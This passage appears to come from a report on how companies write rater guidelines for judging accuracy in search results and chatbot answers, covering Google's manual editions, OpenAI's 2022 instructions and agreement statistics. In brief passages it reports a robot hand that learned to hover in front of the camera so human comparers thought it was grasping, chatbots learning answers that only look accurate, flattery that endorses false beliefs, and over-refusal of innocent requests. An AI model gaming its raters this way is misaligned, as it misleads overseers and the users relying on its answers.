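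Both numbers are approximate. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated the advantage of formulas from past averages and say that only new cases can really test it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier meta-analyses did not properly correct for flaws such as measurement error, which may have biased their estimates. But formulas based on real outcomes have a similar record. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better than clinicians in 63 of them and worse in only eight.

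This is the best evidence that much expert judgement can be written down as rules, and it suggests that a simple rule can do better than the expert who supplied it. There are three reasons to be cautious about applying this evidence to accuracy labels.

A formula copies any misconception its experts share, just as a majority vote does. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised their accuracy to 0.35. A formula built from those averages did no better (0.33), because averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency in the ratings.

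Somebody also has to record the cues before the formula can use them. Goldberg's psychologists received the cues as 11 numbers per patient, but a formula that puts a large weight on "missing patient facts" is useless to a rater who cannot tell when such facts are missing.

Karelaia and Hogarth's data support this concern. Formulas had a smaller advantage when judges had to work out the cues for themselves. On tasks with more than three cues, these judges had an accuracy of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for judges who were given the cue values. Across all tasks, C was also higher when judges found their own cues (0.13 against 0.03), which suggests they used information the researchers had not recorded. C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, although the two groups mostly did different tasks.

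Goldberg needed diagnoses to show that his formulas were better. A company can capture a pharmacist's policy without such an outside standard, but it needs one to tell whether the policy is good.

### Experts' reports about themselves

If a formula can recover an expert's policy, researchers can also use it to check whether the expert described that policy correctly. They ask the expert to divide 100 points among the cues and compare the answer with the weights from regression. Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman did something like this with a small group of stockbrokers in 1972, and found that brokers who had been in the business longer had less insight into their own weights.

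People outside the professions misreport their reasons too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but said they had chosen for quality and denied that position had any effect.

Kahneman and Klein discuss a similar effect called anchoring. If a researcher first asks whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people estimate a much higher average price than if the question mentions $30,000, and they confidently deny that the first number influenced them. Researchers have found anchoring in courtrooms and property valuation as well as in laboratories. A pharmacist who rates an answer after seeing another rater's score might be influenced by that score without knowing it, and would then give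 sincere but mistaken reasons for her own.

A guideline made only from experts' explanations may therefore include reasons that did not produce their verdicts and omit some that did. The verdicts may still be right, just as the neonatal nurses were right before they could explain why.

A guideline writer needs to know when to trust an expert who objects to an answer but cannot say why. Kahneman had studied errors in judgement and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, and they wrote a paper together to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted under two conditions. The situation must offer reliable cues to what is going on, and the expert must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn those cues. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is right.

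Fire commanders and nurses often meet both conditions, because a building collapses or a baby falls ill soon after the judgement. People who forecast political events decades ahead do not, because there are hardly any cues. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

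A professional may meet the conditions for reliable intuition in one task and not in another. Auditors, for example, can be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A hospital pharmacist who sees patients' next blood results can learn which doses were too high, but may never find out whether her sense of how often a side effect occurs is correct. Her unexplained objection to a dose should therefore count for more than her unexplained objection to a claim about how common a side effect is. Raters may get no feedback at all, and if nobody tells them which labels were wrong, rating thousands of answers won't give them intuitions worth trusting.

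### Inferring the steps from what experts do

Policy capturing requires a researcher to choose the cues in advance, and it produces weights, which raters may find hard to use. A language model can instead read experts' actual responses and write steps in ordinary sentences. Cho and colleagues used this method to get the steps they compared with those from interviews, but they studied mathematics tutoring, not fact-checking.

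The tutoring records covered 700 conversations with pupils in grades one to five. The researchers who collected them had also done a cognitive task analysis with four expert tutors and condensed it into three decision steps. Two of these, choosing a strategy and identifying the intention behind it, had ten options each.

Cho and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 320 of the conversations and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. In a second version, they also required exactly three steps, to match the interviews. In a third, they supplied no conversations, so the model could draw only on its training. They then recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, split them into five groups, and had each person reply to five pupils' mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and care. The gap in the table is the experts' average score minus the novices'.

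| Guidance the novices received | Novices | Gap (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 (0.13 to 1.56) |
| Three steps from interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 (−0.28 to 1.13) |
| Steps the model wrote without conversations | 85 | 0.48 (−0.24 to 1.21) |
| Three steps the model inferred from conversations | 94 | 0.46 (−0.25 to 1.18) |
| Steps the model inferred from conversations, any number | 91 | −0.09 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

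The unrestricted steps inferred from conversations narrowed the gap by about half a point more than the interview steps did, a statistically significant difference. The intervals are wide, so novices in that group may still have been somewhat worse than experts.

Cho and colleagues interpret this as support for Polanyi, arguing that the experts' behaviour contained knowledge their explanations did not. Other results in the table make that harder to conclude. When the model had to fit what it inferred into three steps, its guidance was no better than the experts' own. The experts' knowledge had also been condensed into three steps, so part of their disadvantage may come from the format rather than an inability to explain themselves. The format does not fully explain the result, because the model wrote nine steps when it had no conversations to work from, and those did no better than the guidance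 from the interviews.

Novices with the unrestricted steps scored 0.82 points closer to the experts on care than novices with the interview steps, but the two groups did not differ significantly on usefulness, which is closer to knowing how to teach mathematics. The second of the eight inferred steps was to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of replies from novices given these steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". In the interview version, encouraging the pupil was one option in a long list.

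GPT-4o may also have overvalued such openings. In a separate test, it used the inferred steps to write its own replies and rated them 0.68 points above the real experts' replies. Eight experienced tutors scored a sample of the replies, and the rank correlation between their scores and GPT-4o's was 0.79 for care but only 0.54 for usefulness. Cho and colleagues also used models from two other companies as scorers and got broadly similar results. That makes a quirk of GPT-4o less likely, but language models could still share the same preference.

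A company could try the same method on accuracy by giving a model several hundred answers labelled by both pharmacists and lay raters, and asking what the pharmacists do differently. The tutoring results suggest that the model would need many cases, because steps inferred from one to three conversations gave unstable results. The model might also return a superficial rule, the equivalent of "Great job", such as preferring answers that cite an official source. Lay raters could easily follow that rule and agree with pharmacists more often, but still miss a wrong dose in a well-referenced answer.

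Contrasting similar cases may reduce this risk. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a labelling system that learns from its errors. When the system labels an item wrongly, it retrieves two similar items that it labelled correctly, and a language model writes a rule that distinguishes them. The system keeps a rule only if more than one error supports it. On seven tasks, including extracting medical terms and classifying images, it was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the best alternative. But a label counted as correct if at least two of five human annotators had chosen it, so the rules would reproduce an error that the annotators shared.

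### Examples and comparisons instead of rules

An expert who cannot state a rule can often point to a good answer and a bad one. Guideline writers can include these as examples and leave raters to work out the pattern. But an example has many features, and raters can't tell from the example alone which ones matter. If the only model answer about aspirin mentions bleeding, cites the USPSTF and runs to three paragraphs, a rater might start rewarding long answers.

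The tutoring experiment gives some idea of how much examples help on their own. All five groups saw the same three conversations with expert replies, but the group with no guidance saw them without any explanation. That group finished 0.84 points behind the experts, compared with 0.43 for the group that also had the interview steps and an explanation of how two of those steps applied. More than three examples might have helped, but novices seem to have benefited from being told what the examples illustrated.

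An example is clearer when it is a pair of answers that differ in only one respect. A pharmacist could take an answer that recommends aspirin and mentions the risk of bleeding, delete the sentence about bleeding, and explain why the shorter version should get a lower mark. A rater can learn from the pair that the bleeding risk is clinically important, which the rule "mark the answer down if it omits clinically important information" doesn't specify. But the pharmacist still has to think of the omission before creating the pair.

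People can choose the better of two outputs without anyone having to explain what makes it better, as in the comparisons that trained InstructGPT's reward model. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which prepared the way for RLHF in language models, Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Backflips are easy to recognise but hard to define in terms of joint angles and speeds. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked more like a backflip. After about 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one.

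Learning from comparisons avoids the bottleneck because experts don't have to explain their judgements. If a pharmacist reliably prefers the safer of two answers for reasons she cannot state, the reward model may learn to prefer it too. But the knowledge is then stored only as numbers in the model, so nobody can give it to a new rater or easily check it for mistakes. A pharmacist who disagrees with a score also has no written rule to correct.

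As with InstructGPT, the model learns only from what the person noticed. OpenAI's announcement of the 2017 work described a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to hover between the object and the camera. The hand appeared to be grasping the object, and the people comparing the clips approved. A chatbot could similarly learn to give answers that only look accurate to the rater. Having a pharmacist compare the answers would prevent some of this, but not when both answers contain the same mistake.

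### Criteria that change during grading

All of these methods work better if the expert's standard stays the same while somebody records it, but Shankar and colleagues found that it often changes. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), they asked nine people who worked with language models to grade outputs with a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also led them to change those criteria. They added new ones when they saw unexpected kinds of failure, and they reinterpreted old ones to suit what the model tended to produce. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift.

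The study had only nine participants, too few to show how common drift is, and they were not experts judging facts in their own field. A pharmacist might change her mind less often about whether a dose exceeds the maximum. She could more easily change it about which omissions matter, because she cannot list the ways an answer might go wrong until she has read many answers. When a company changes its model, the new one may also make mistakes that criteria written for the old outputs don't cover.

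Some drift is useful because it brings out relational knowledge that an interview missed. Annotation projects often allow for it by running a pilot round. For each of their tasks, Ke and colleagues had ten annotators label about 50 items, collected the annotators' questions, and revised the guideline before starting the main round of 1,500 items. Afterwards, Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.835 for classifying billing scenarios but only 0.388 for a medical privacy task with just two labels. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the items, but some of it may come from problems that did not appear in the pilot.

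If an expert's standard keeps drifting after the pilot, her labels will reflect more than one standard. Suppose a pharmacist grades 300 answers and only realises at number 180 that an answer about aspirin should mention ulcers. She marks down that answer and any later ones with the same omission, but any earlier ones keep their high marks. Unless she regrades them, a reward model trained on her labels will learn from both standards as if they were one.

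## Writing the rules: guidelines for search and chatbot raters

Once a company has collected its experts' criteria, it has to turn them into a document that thousands of raters can follow, and revise it when the criteria change. Google's search guidelines are the best public record of this work, because anyone can compare the editions. AI developers publish much less. OpenAI released part of its instructions to InstructGPT's contractors in 2022, but later chatbot guidelines have mostly become public through leaks to journalists.

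### Google's search guidelines from 2015 to 2026

*Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) reports that copies of Google's manual leaked in 2008, 2011 and 2012. In 2013 Google released a 43-page summary of the 161 pages that raters were using, and in November 2015 it published the full manual, by then 160 pages long. This version asked raters to assess a page's expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness (E-A-T). Accounts differ on whether these criteria entered the manual in 2013 or 2014. In July 2018 Google rewrote much of the manual's language about quality around them.

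Several later revisions affected how raters deal with accuracy:

| Edition | Change |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2022 (167 pages) | Google narrows its class of high-risk topics to those that need a high level of accuracy to prevent significant harm |
| 15 December 2022 | Google adds first-hand experience to E-A-T, making it E-E-A-T, and puts trust at the centre |
| 5 March 2024 (170 pages) | Significant factual inaccuracies become a mark of an untrustworthy page |
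| 23 January 2025 (181 pages) | Google defines generative AI for the first time and lets raters give the lowest rating to automated content that adds little value |
| 11 September 2025 (182 pages) | Google adds examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, and updates its definition of high-risk topics |

The September 2025 edition was still current in October 2026, when Google expanded a help page for website owners. *Google Updates Helpful Content Page With Main Content & EOT/SA* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes the new text, which lists what raters look for in a page's main content: effort, originality, talent or skill, and accuracy.

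Google calls high-risk topics "Your Money or Your Life", or YMYL. They include health, safety, personal finance and elections, and pages about them must meet a higher standard. *Google Updates Search Quality Raters Guidelines On July 28th* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2022) reproduces a change log showing that Google added a table of examples when it narrowed the category. In the current version of the table, when to go to the emergency room is a clear YMYL topic, how often to replace a toothbrush may be one, and how often to wash jeans is not.

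Raters who are still unsure can ask whether a careful person would consult experts to prevent harm, and whether most people would be content to ask their friends. The answer to both can be yes. A careful person would ask a pharmacist which painkiller is safe after heavy drinking, while most people would probably ask a friend. The rater then has to decide which question matters more, and someone who doesn't know that some painkillers are riskier after alcohol may choose the lower standard.

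In September 2025 Google also rewrote the category for topics that affect society. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) prints both versions. The old definition listed issues of public interest and trust in public institutions, and ended with "etc." The new one names elections and voting, so raters no longer have to guess whether those count. But it also includes any other informational topic about government, civics or society that affects people's lives, and that leaves raters as much to interpret as "etc." did.

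Google usually presents its revisions as clarifications. Google (2023) denied that the changes it made that November involved any "major or foundational shifts". In Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025), a spokesperson says the September 2025 edition made small clarifications and added a handful of new examples. The rules may have changed little, but raters learn what a rule means from its examples, so a new example can change how they apply a rule even if the rule itself stays the same.

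Small changes of this kind could matter, because Google combines ratings into a score from 0 to 100, called information satisfaction. Rijo reports that Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, estimated in court that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the score by roughly half a point. If a new example made raters slightly stricter, the score could fall by a similar amount with no change in the search results.

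### Where search raters check facts and where they check signs

Raters using Google's *General Guidelines* (2025) may give two kinds of rating. Page Quality measures how well a page achieves its purpose, regardless of the query, and runs from Lowest to Highest. Needs Met measures how well a result serves someone who typed a particular query, and runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets. Accuracy counts towards both ratings, but raters only sometimes check it directly.

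Raters check accuracy most directly when a query asks for a simple fact. Before giving a result the top Needs Met rating, they must verify the answer and, if the subject has an expert consensus, confirm that the answer matches it. In one example, a result gives a phone number for Air Canada. Google tells the rater to compare it with the number on the airline's website and to choose Fails to Meet because the two differ. The same rating goes to a result claiming that somebody invented stairs in 1948, and to one that translates "wedding" into Spanish as "mañana", which means "tomorrow".

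These rules leave little room for dispute because Google applies them only to simple factual queries. It defines these as questions where most people would agree on the correct answer and could give it in a sentence or two, or in a short list. Any careful rater can check such an answer without expertise. A question about adjusting five medicines for a patient with poor kidney function doesn't fit this definition.

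Google still requires accuracy on harder subjects. To earn Highly Meets, the second-highest rating, a medical page must represent well-established medical consensus, unless the person searching is clearly looking for an alternative view. Multiple or significant factual errors make an informational page untrustworthy, which leads to the lowest Page Quality rating. Health advice that contradicts well-established consensus and could cause serious harm also leads to the lowest rating. Raters have to research important claims, but only "to the extent the task time allows".

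Much of the work is therefore looking for signs that a page is likely to be accurate. Google requires raters to research a website's reputation in every Page Quality task. For YMYL topics, they should rely on what experts in the field say about the site. One example in the manual is the website of the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital. Wikipedia described it as one of the top four hospitals in the United States, and news articles confirmed this. Google concludes that "users can trust medical information on this website", without checking any of that information.

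Judging a page by its website's reputation is sensible for medical advice, since a leading hospital probably makes fewer mistakes than an anonymous blog. But every page on a site shares the same reputation, so reputation can't help a rater find the page that is wrong. Google tells raters that official, expert and academic websites can also carry harmful content, which they should rate Lowest regardless of the source. Raters still have to notice the error, and a good reputation gives them less reason to look for one.

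Signs of unreliability can also lower a rating when no one has identified a false statement. Google gives poor ratings to an example article about the symptoms of dehydration, describing the information as untrustworthy and potentially misleading and noting that the page has no evidence of medical expertise. Every symptom on the page might be correct. In another example, a user asks how long the film *Oppenheimer* is, and the result quotes one of its actors, who thinks it is "almost three hours". Google rates the result Fails to Meet because the actor's uncertainty gives the reader no confidence in the answer.

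Of these signs, expertise and reputation have some connection with accuracy, while effort, which Google defines by how much a person worked on the content, has a weaker one. A page generated automatically from a good source could be correct and still get a low rating for its lack of effort, originality and added value. A page that took months of work can also be wrong throughout. This is reasonable for Page Quality, since Google wants that rating to cover more than accuracy, but it means a Page Quality score can't be used as an accuracy label.

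Publishing the signs gives website owners a reason to imitate them. Google now warns raters about AI-generated articles credited to invented authors with AI-generated portraits, and about people who falsely claim to be medical professionals. It acknowledges that "no list of deceptive page types will be complete", because deceptive websites keep changing as people learn to recognise them. A rule about a sign may therefore need replacing even when the underlying facts have not changed.

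### Applying the search rules to old medical advice

Suppose a hospital's website still recommends aspirin to people in their fifties, based on the USPSTF's 2016 advice. A rater who relies on the hospital's excellent reputation and the fact that its doctors wrote the page would give the page a high Page Quality rating. But a rater who looks up the current recommendation would find that it changed in 2022, and would have to decide whether the old advice could cause serious harm.

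The Needs Met rating is also hard to choose. Google rules out Highly Meets for outdated or inaccurate pages. It allows Moderately Meets for results that are "slightly out of date" when the query benefits from recent content, but a few lines later says that results with this rating are not out of date. Slightly Meets can apply to outdated information, and Fails to Meet to information that is incorrect or very outdated. The rater has to decide whether a recommendation from 2016 is slightly outdated, outdated, very outdated or incorrect, and two raters who know that the panel changed its advice could easily disagree.

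A guideline writer could fix this problem with one sentence: "If the body that issued a medical recommendation has replaced it, treat the old one as incorrect." The contradiction about Moderately Meets would also be easy to correct. Both problems come from drafting, not from any limit on what words can express, and such errors are easy to miss in a 182-page manual.

Elsewhere, Google's rules capture a distinction that people might find hard to put into words. They tell raters to ignore an error about a celebrity's height when deciding whether a page is harmfully misleading. But when somebody searches for the height of the chef Julia Child, the answer must be correct to earn the top rating. The importance of this kind of error depends on what the reader wanted to know.

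Google applies similar rules to AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable observed that the new examples seemed to mirror earlier ones for featured snippets, which are passages that Google extracts from web pages. Raters can judge whether either kind of answer is useful and correct in the same way, but a snippet repeats its source, whereas an AI-written summary can add an error that no source contains. To trace such an error, a rater would also need Rashkin and colleagues' test, which compares each statement with the passage it cites.

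### OpenAI's instructions of 2022

OpenAI's raters judged whole answers to many kinds of requests, so they could not rely on the reputation of a website. The company told them to look for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless. It defined "truthful" as accurate and not misleading, and gave examples that cover three of the four definitions of accuracy. A summary should not add details that are missing from its source. An output should not make clearly false claims about the world, such as that Hillary Clinton has served time in prison. And if a user asks why Clinton went to jail, the output should correct the false premise rather than reply that the reason is unclear.

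A layperson can easily recognise all these failures. The rater can see that the invented detail is missing from the text in front of them, and most adults who follow the news know that Clinton has not been to prison. The published excerpt has no example of an answer that sounds right to most people but that an expert would object to, such as ChatGPT's reply about Paxlovid and verapamil. It also has no guidance on which sources to consult when the rater doesn't know the answer.

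Raters also needed to know what to do when the most helpful output was not the most truthful. In the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to favour the more truthful or harmless output in most cases. They should rank a more helpful output higher only if it met three conditions:

1. It was much more helpful than the other output.
2. It was only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task did not belong to a high-stakes domain, such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice.

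Suppose a user asks for a weekend plan for Rome. One output is a detailed itinerary that gives the wrong closing time for a museum, and the other is a vague list of sights with no errors. The itinerary is much more helpful and the subject is not high-stakes, so the rater should prefer the itinerary if they consider the error slight. If the museum is closed all weekend, the rater has to decide whether the itinerary is still only slightly less truthful. OpenAI's conditions list the factors to weigh but include no scale for measuring them.

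In a medical question, the third condition prevents a helpful answer from beating a more truthful one, but only if the rater knows which is more truthful. For example, one output might reassure a patient that Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together, while another gives a longer, hesitant warning about blood pressure. A rater who doesn't know about the interaction may see no difference in truthfulness and choose the reassuring answer because it is clearer. As far as she could tell, she would have followed the rule. She can learn from the rule how much an error should count, which is part of an expert's judgement, but she still needs to know about the interaction to recognise the error.

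OpenAI ended with a more general test, telling raters to ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. It conceded that the trade-offs could be difficult and told them to "use your best judgment". The test is useful for tone and convenience, where the rater resembles the eventual user. It is less useful for accuracy, since a user who needs to ask about a drug interaction cannot recognise the right answer either.

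When contractors labelled the training data, the priorities were different, and OpenAI told them to treat helpfulness as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. A rater could therefore have ranked the same pair of outputs one way for training and the opposite way for evaluation, even after noticing the same errors both times. The reward model learned from the training rankings, which put helpfulness first.

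OpenAI said it was looking into ways to have models sometimes put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training, particularly by refusing some requests. It noted that developers may want to adjust what a model refuses because different applications carry different risks, and that a model might learn to refuse innocent requests too. These are reasons to be cautious about refusals, but they don't explain why a rater should prefer the less truthful of two answers when neither is a refusal.

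OpenAI also amended the instructions during the project, when raters found them confusing or when the researchers better understood what they wanted to measure. This is the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues described, at the scale of a company.

### Recording opinions or applying a standard

"Use your best judgment" can mean that a rater should work out how the company's standard applies to an unusual case, or that she should give her own opinion. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish between these two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Descriptive guidelines encourage raters to give their own views, so that the labels record the range of opinion. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters are told to set their views aside and apply one standard. The researchers recommend that anyone collecting labels explicitly choose one of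 these aims, because it determines what the labels are useful for.

The choice also determines what disagreement between raters means. If a company wants to know whether people find an answer friendly, two raters who disagree may both have given good labels, but if they disagree about whether an answer exceeds a drug's maximum dose, at least one of them has made a mistake or read the rule differently. Accuracy labels are normally meant to be prescriptive, since the maximum dose doesn't depend on who is rating the answer.

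*Comparison Labeling Instructions*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2023), is a clear example of a descriptive guideline. In June of that year, Lambert asked raters to judge, on a scale from 1 to 8, which of two chatbot responses was more helpful. He defined "helpful" as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". Lambert based the instructions partly on OpenAI's, but his criteria don't mention truthfulness. He lists two reasons why a response might be unhelpful: it promises to do the task without doing it, or it turns into an imaginary conversation that nobody asked for.

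Labels from such a guideline are a fair record of what people prefer. They become a problem if a developer treats them as evidence of what is correct, because raters can follow the rules and still choose a response that repeats a popular misconception. Lambert did tell raters unfamiliar with a topic to do light research or skip the task, which would catch some errors.

Google's search manual is mostly prescriptive. Raters must follow the instructions and examples, and must not base their ratings on personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs or political views. But Google also tells them to use their best judgement and to represent the cultural standards of the place they are rating for, so they must also predict other people's reactions. That makes sense for deciding whether a result would satisfy somebody in Texas, but it would be a mistake for deciding whether aspirin is safe, because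 most people in Texas may be wrong about that.

OpenAI's 2022 instructions mix prescriptive and descriptive guidance. The trade-off rule is prescriptive because raters must use it to rank outputs whatever their own preferences. The closing question about the customer assistant is descriptive because raters answer it according to what they would like to receive. One rater following the rule and another relying on the question could rank the same outputs differently, and the labels wouldn't show which instruction each had used.

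### When raters lack the expertise

Guidelines also have to tell raters what to do when they don't understand an answer. Google's search manual requires raters to tell their employer if they are not very familiar with the language and location of a task, but it has no similar requirement for the subject of the page. It lists three things a successful Page Quality rater needs: an ordinary user's experience of the web, a thorough knowledge of the guidelines, and practice.

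Contractors who rated answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, used to be told to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to judge it, according to Android Authority. In December 2024, GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, told them that Google had replaced this rule with an instruction to rate the parts they understood. According to Engadget, they could then skip a prompt only if a large part of the information was missing, or if the content was harmful and they needed to sign a consent form first.

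Engadget describes correspondence in which one contractor objected that the change could reduce accuracy, because prompts would no longer pass to someone with more expertise. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on matters like formatting, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the contractors also assessed content. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* lists truthfulness among the things they assessed, and gives the example of a specialised cardiology question that a contractor with no scientific background could previously have skipped.

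Skipping also has a disadvantage: if no specialist is available, the hardest answers get no ratings. Even a partial rating of a cardiology answer could show that the answer contradicts itself. How much harm the new rule does depends on how Google uses the notes. If Google ignores the truthfulness rating whenever a rater adds a note, and sends the answer to a cardiologist, it loses little. If it averages that rating with the others, a guess counts as much as an informed judgement.

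The old rule also relied on raters to recognise what they didn't know, but only once for a whole prompt. Under the new rule, they must do this for each part of an answer, which is harder. A contractor may recognise that she doesn't understand a paragraph about heart rhythms but wrongly think she understands the plain sentence about aspirin below it.

### Instructions in 2025 and 2026

Less is public about the accuracy rules that chatbot raters follow now. The news site 404 Media has obtained some of OpenAI's recent instructions. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes Project Lily, in which hundreds of contractors read conversations between ChatGPT and real users, then rate and criticise the responses. Among other things, they check that ChatGPT does not flatter the user too much or present itself as too human. Both checks concern manner, although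 flattery can also affect accuracy if a model agrees with a user's false belief.

OpenAI may have more than ten thousand contractors, and some of them review the work of others. An OpenAI document forbids these reviewers to use AI for any part of their job, including translation and the grammar checker Grammarly. They also have to catch contractors who use AI, without relying on detection software, which the document calls unreliable. Reviewers look for signs such as repeated words, characteristic punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and the document tells them to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue".

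This instruction gives reviewers a list of signs but leaves the decision to their judgement. A fixed rule, such as rejecting any comment with more than two dashes, would be easy to apply but would penalize people who like dashes. The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions to the contractor, because people who know the signs can hide them. Collins named secrecy as one reason knowledge can remain tacit, and here a company deliberately withholds part of its standard from raters. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but a wrongly accused contractor can't learn what made the reviewer suspect her.

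The ban on AI is meant to ensure that the labels reflect human judgement. It also removes a quick way for raters to look up unfamiliar claims, which may be a good thing if the chatbot they would have used makes the same mistakes as the one they are rating. Mercor, a company that supplies contractors to OpenAI, told Cox that it hires experts for "their expertise and judgement". People who already know the subject need less instruction from the guideline, but relying on their knowledge leaves more of the standard unwritten.

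Guidelines don't work if raters ignore them. Another contractor, who had trained models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor suspected that one saboteur among hundreds of raters doesn't make much difference, and that may be right. But a company can't tell from an odd label alone whether the rule was unclear, the rater lacked knowledge, or the rater didn't care.

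### Giving reasons as well as rules

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles for its model Claude with a document that explains why Claude should behave in certain ways (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). Anthropic expects a model that understands these reasons to handle unforeseen situations better. The company keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, and acknowledges that specific rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test.

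The constitution guides a model in training, not human raters, so it is not evidence that giving raters reasons would improve their labels. But anyone who writes a rater guideline must also choose whether to give reasons for its rules. A pharmacist who requires answers about aspirin to mention bleeding could add that a reader who has had an ulcer might take aspirin and be seriously hurt. A rater who knows the reason can apply it to an answer about another drug that causes bleeding, even though the rule names only aspirin.

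She can do this only if she knows that the other drug causes bleeding. A language model trained on many texts about drugs may be able to supply that fact, but a lay rater often can't. Reasons therefore help most when the reader already has much of the relevant knowledge and needs to know how to apply it. For a rater without that knowledge, a plain list of the drugs that need a warning might work better, even though it would be longer and go out of date.

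Reasons also make it harder to check whether a rater has followed the guideline. With the plain rule, a reviewer only has to see whether the rater marked down an answer about aspirin that didn't mention bleeding. If the guideline instead asks raters to protect vulnerable readers, two raters can cite that reason and choose different labels. A company that values agreement between raters may prefer the rule even where the reason would lead a good rater to better decisions.

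### What has changed since 2015

The clearest trend in Google's manual is towards more examples, which Google added in July 2022, January 2025 and September 2025. The current edition also has a section on how raters should use them. Genius Media Group's *Written Statement for the Record* (2019), submitted to a committee of the US House of Representatives, attaches the introduction to the May 2019 edition, whose table of contents lists no such section. Examples can show a rater what "slightly inaccurate" means for a weather forecast or an evacuation route.

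Google has added to the signs that raters look for, most obviously with first-hand experience in 2022, but it has also asked them to check accuracy itself. The March 2024 edition made factual errors a reason to distrust a page, and the current one requires accuracy for the highest Needs Met ratings. Raters have more direct checks to make than the emphasis on E-E-A-T might suggest, but they still depend on signs to make those checks on specialised subjects.

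It is harder to say whether raters have more discretion. Google narrowed the YMYL class in 2022 but added a broad closing phrase to one of its categories in 2025. Gemini's raters could no longer decline a prompt, but they had to decide which parts of it they were fit to judge. OpenAI already relied on its contractors' best judgement in 2022, and its recent reviewers have to weigh an overall pattern. The published instructions come from different companies and tasks, so they don't show a general trend towards stricter rules or freer judgement.

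The manual grew by only about 14% in ten years, from 160 pages in 2015 to 182 in 2025, and it shrank between 2020 and July 2022, from 175 pages to 167. Google removes outdated and redundant examples as well as adding new ones. Nayak testified that raters must read the guidelines, internalise them and pass a test before they start, which limits how many examples Google can usefully include.

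## Measuring whether raters agree

Passing a test shows that a rater has learned the guideline, but two raters who passed may still label a new answer differently. The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two raters chose the same label. If errors are rare, raw agreement can be high even when the raters seldom agree about which answers are wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

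Suppose two pharmacists check the same 100 claims about drugs. Each flags 10 as incorrect, but they have only four in common.

| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| A passes | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 88 claims (4 + 84), so their raw agreement is 0.88. But two people who each flagged 10 claims at random would also agree on most of them. The chance that both flag a given claim is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that both pass it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes 0.82 in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

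κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance.

Most of the raw agreement comes from the 84 claims that neither pharmacist flagged. Each pharmacist flagged 10 claims. If they had flagged entirely different ones, they would still have agreed on 80% of all claims, and kappa would have been −0.11. They agreed on only four of the 16 claims that at least one of them flagged.

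The same raw agreement means more when errors are common. If each pharmacist had flagged half the claims, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.76. Peisakhovsky and colleagues had two people check 150 of their summaries and got a similar result, with raw agreement of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.73. By contrast, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes three experts who checked a language model's annotations of 25 records of AI agents doing research. The experts agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly every label was "correct". A kappa that low could mean the experts disagreed about what an error was, or just that they had very few errors to agree on.

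Some researchers therefore use a statistic that ignores how common each label is. Randolph's kappa sets chance agreement at one divided by the number of labels. With two labels it equals 2p_o − 1, which some papers call PABAK, so the pharmacists would score 0.76 and the three experts about 0.85. This statistic doesn't penalise raters when errors are rare, but it gives them full credit for passing claims that almost anyone would pass. A score of 0.76 shouldn't reassure a company that wants to catch dangerous errors, because its pharmacists agreed on only a quarter of the claims that either of them flagged.

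Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. For larger groups, researchers can average it over every pair or use Krippendorff's alpha, which is based on disagreement:

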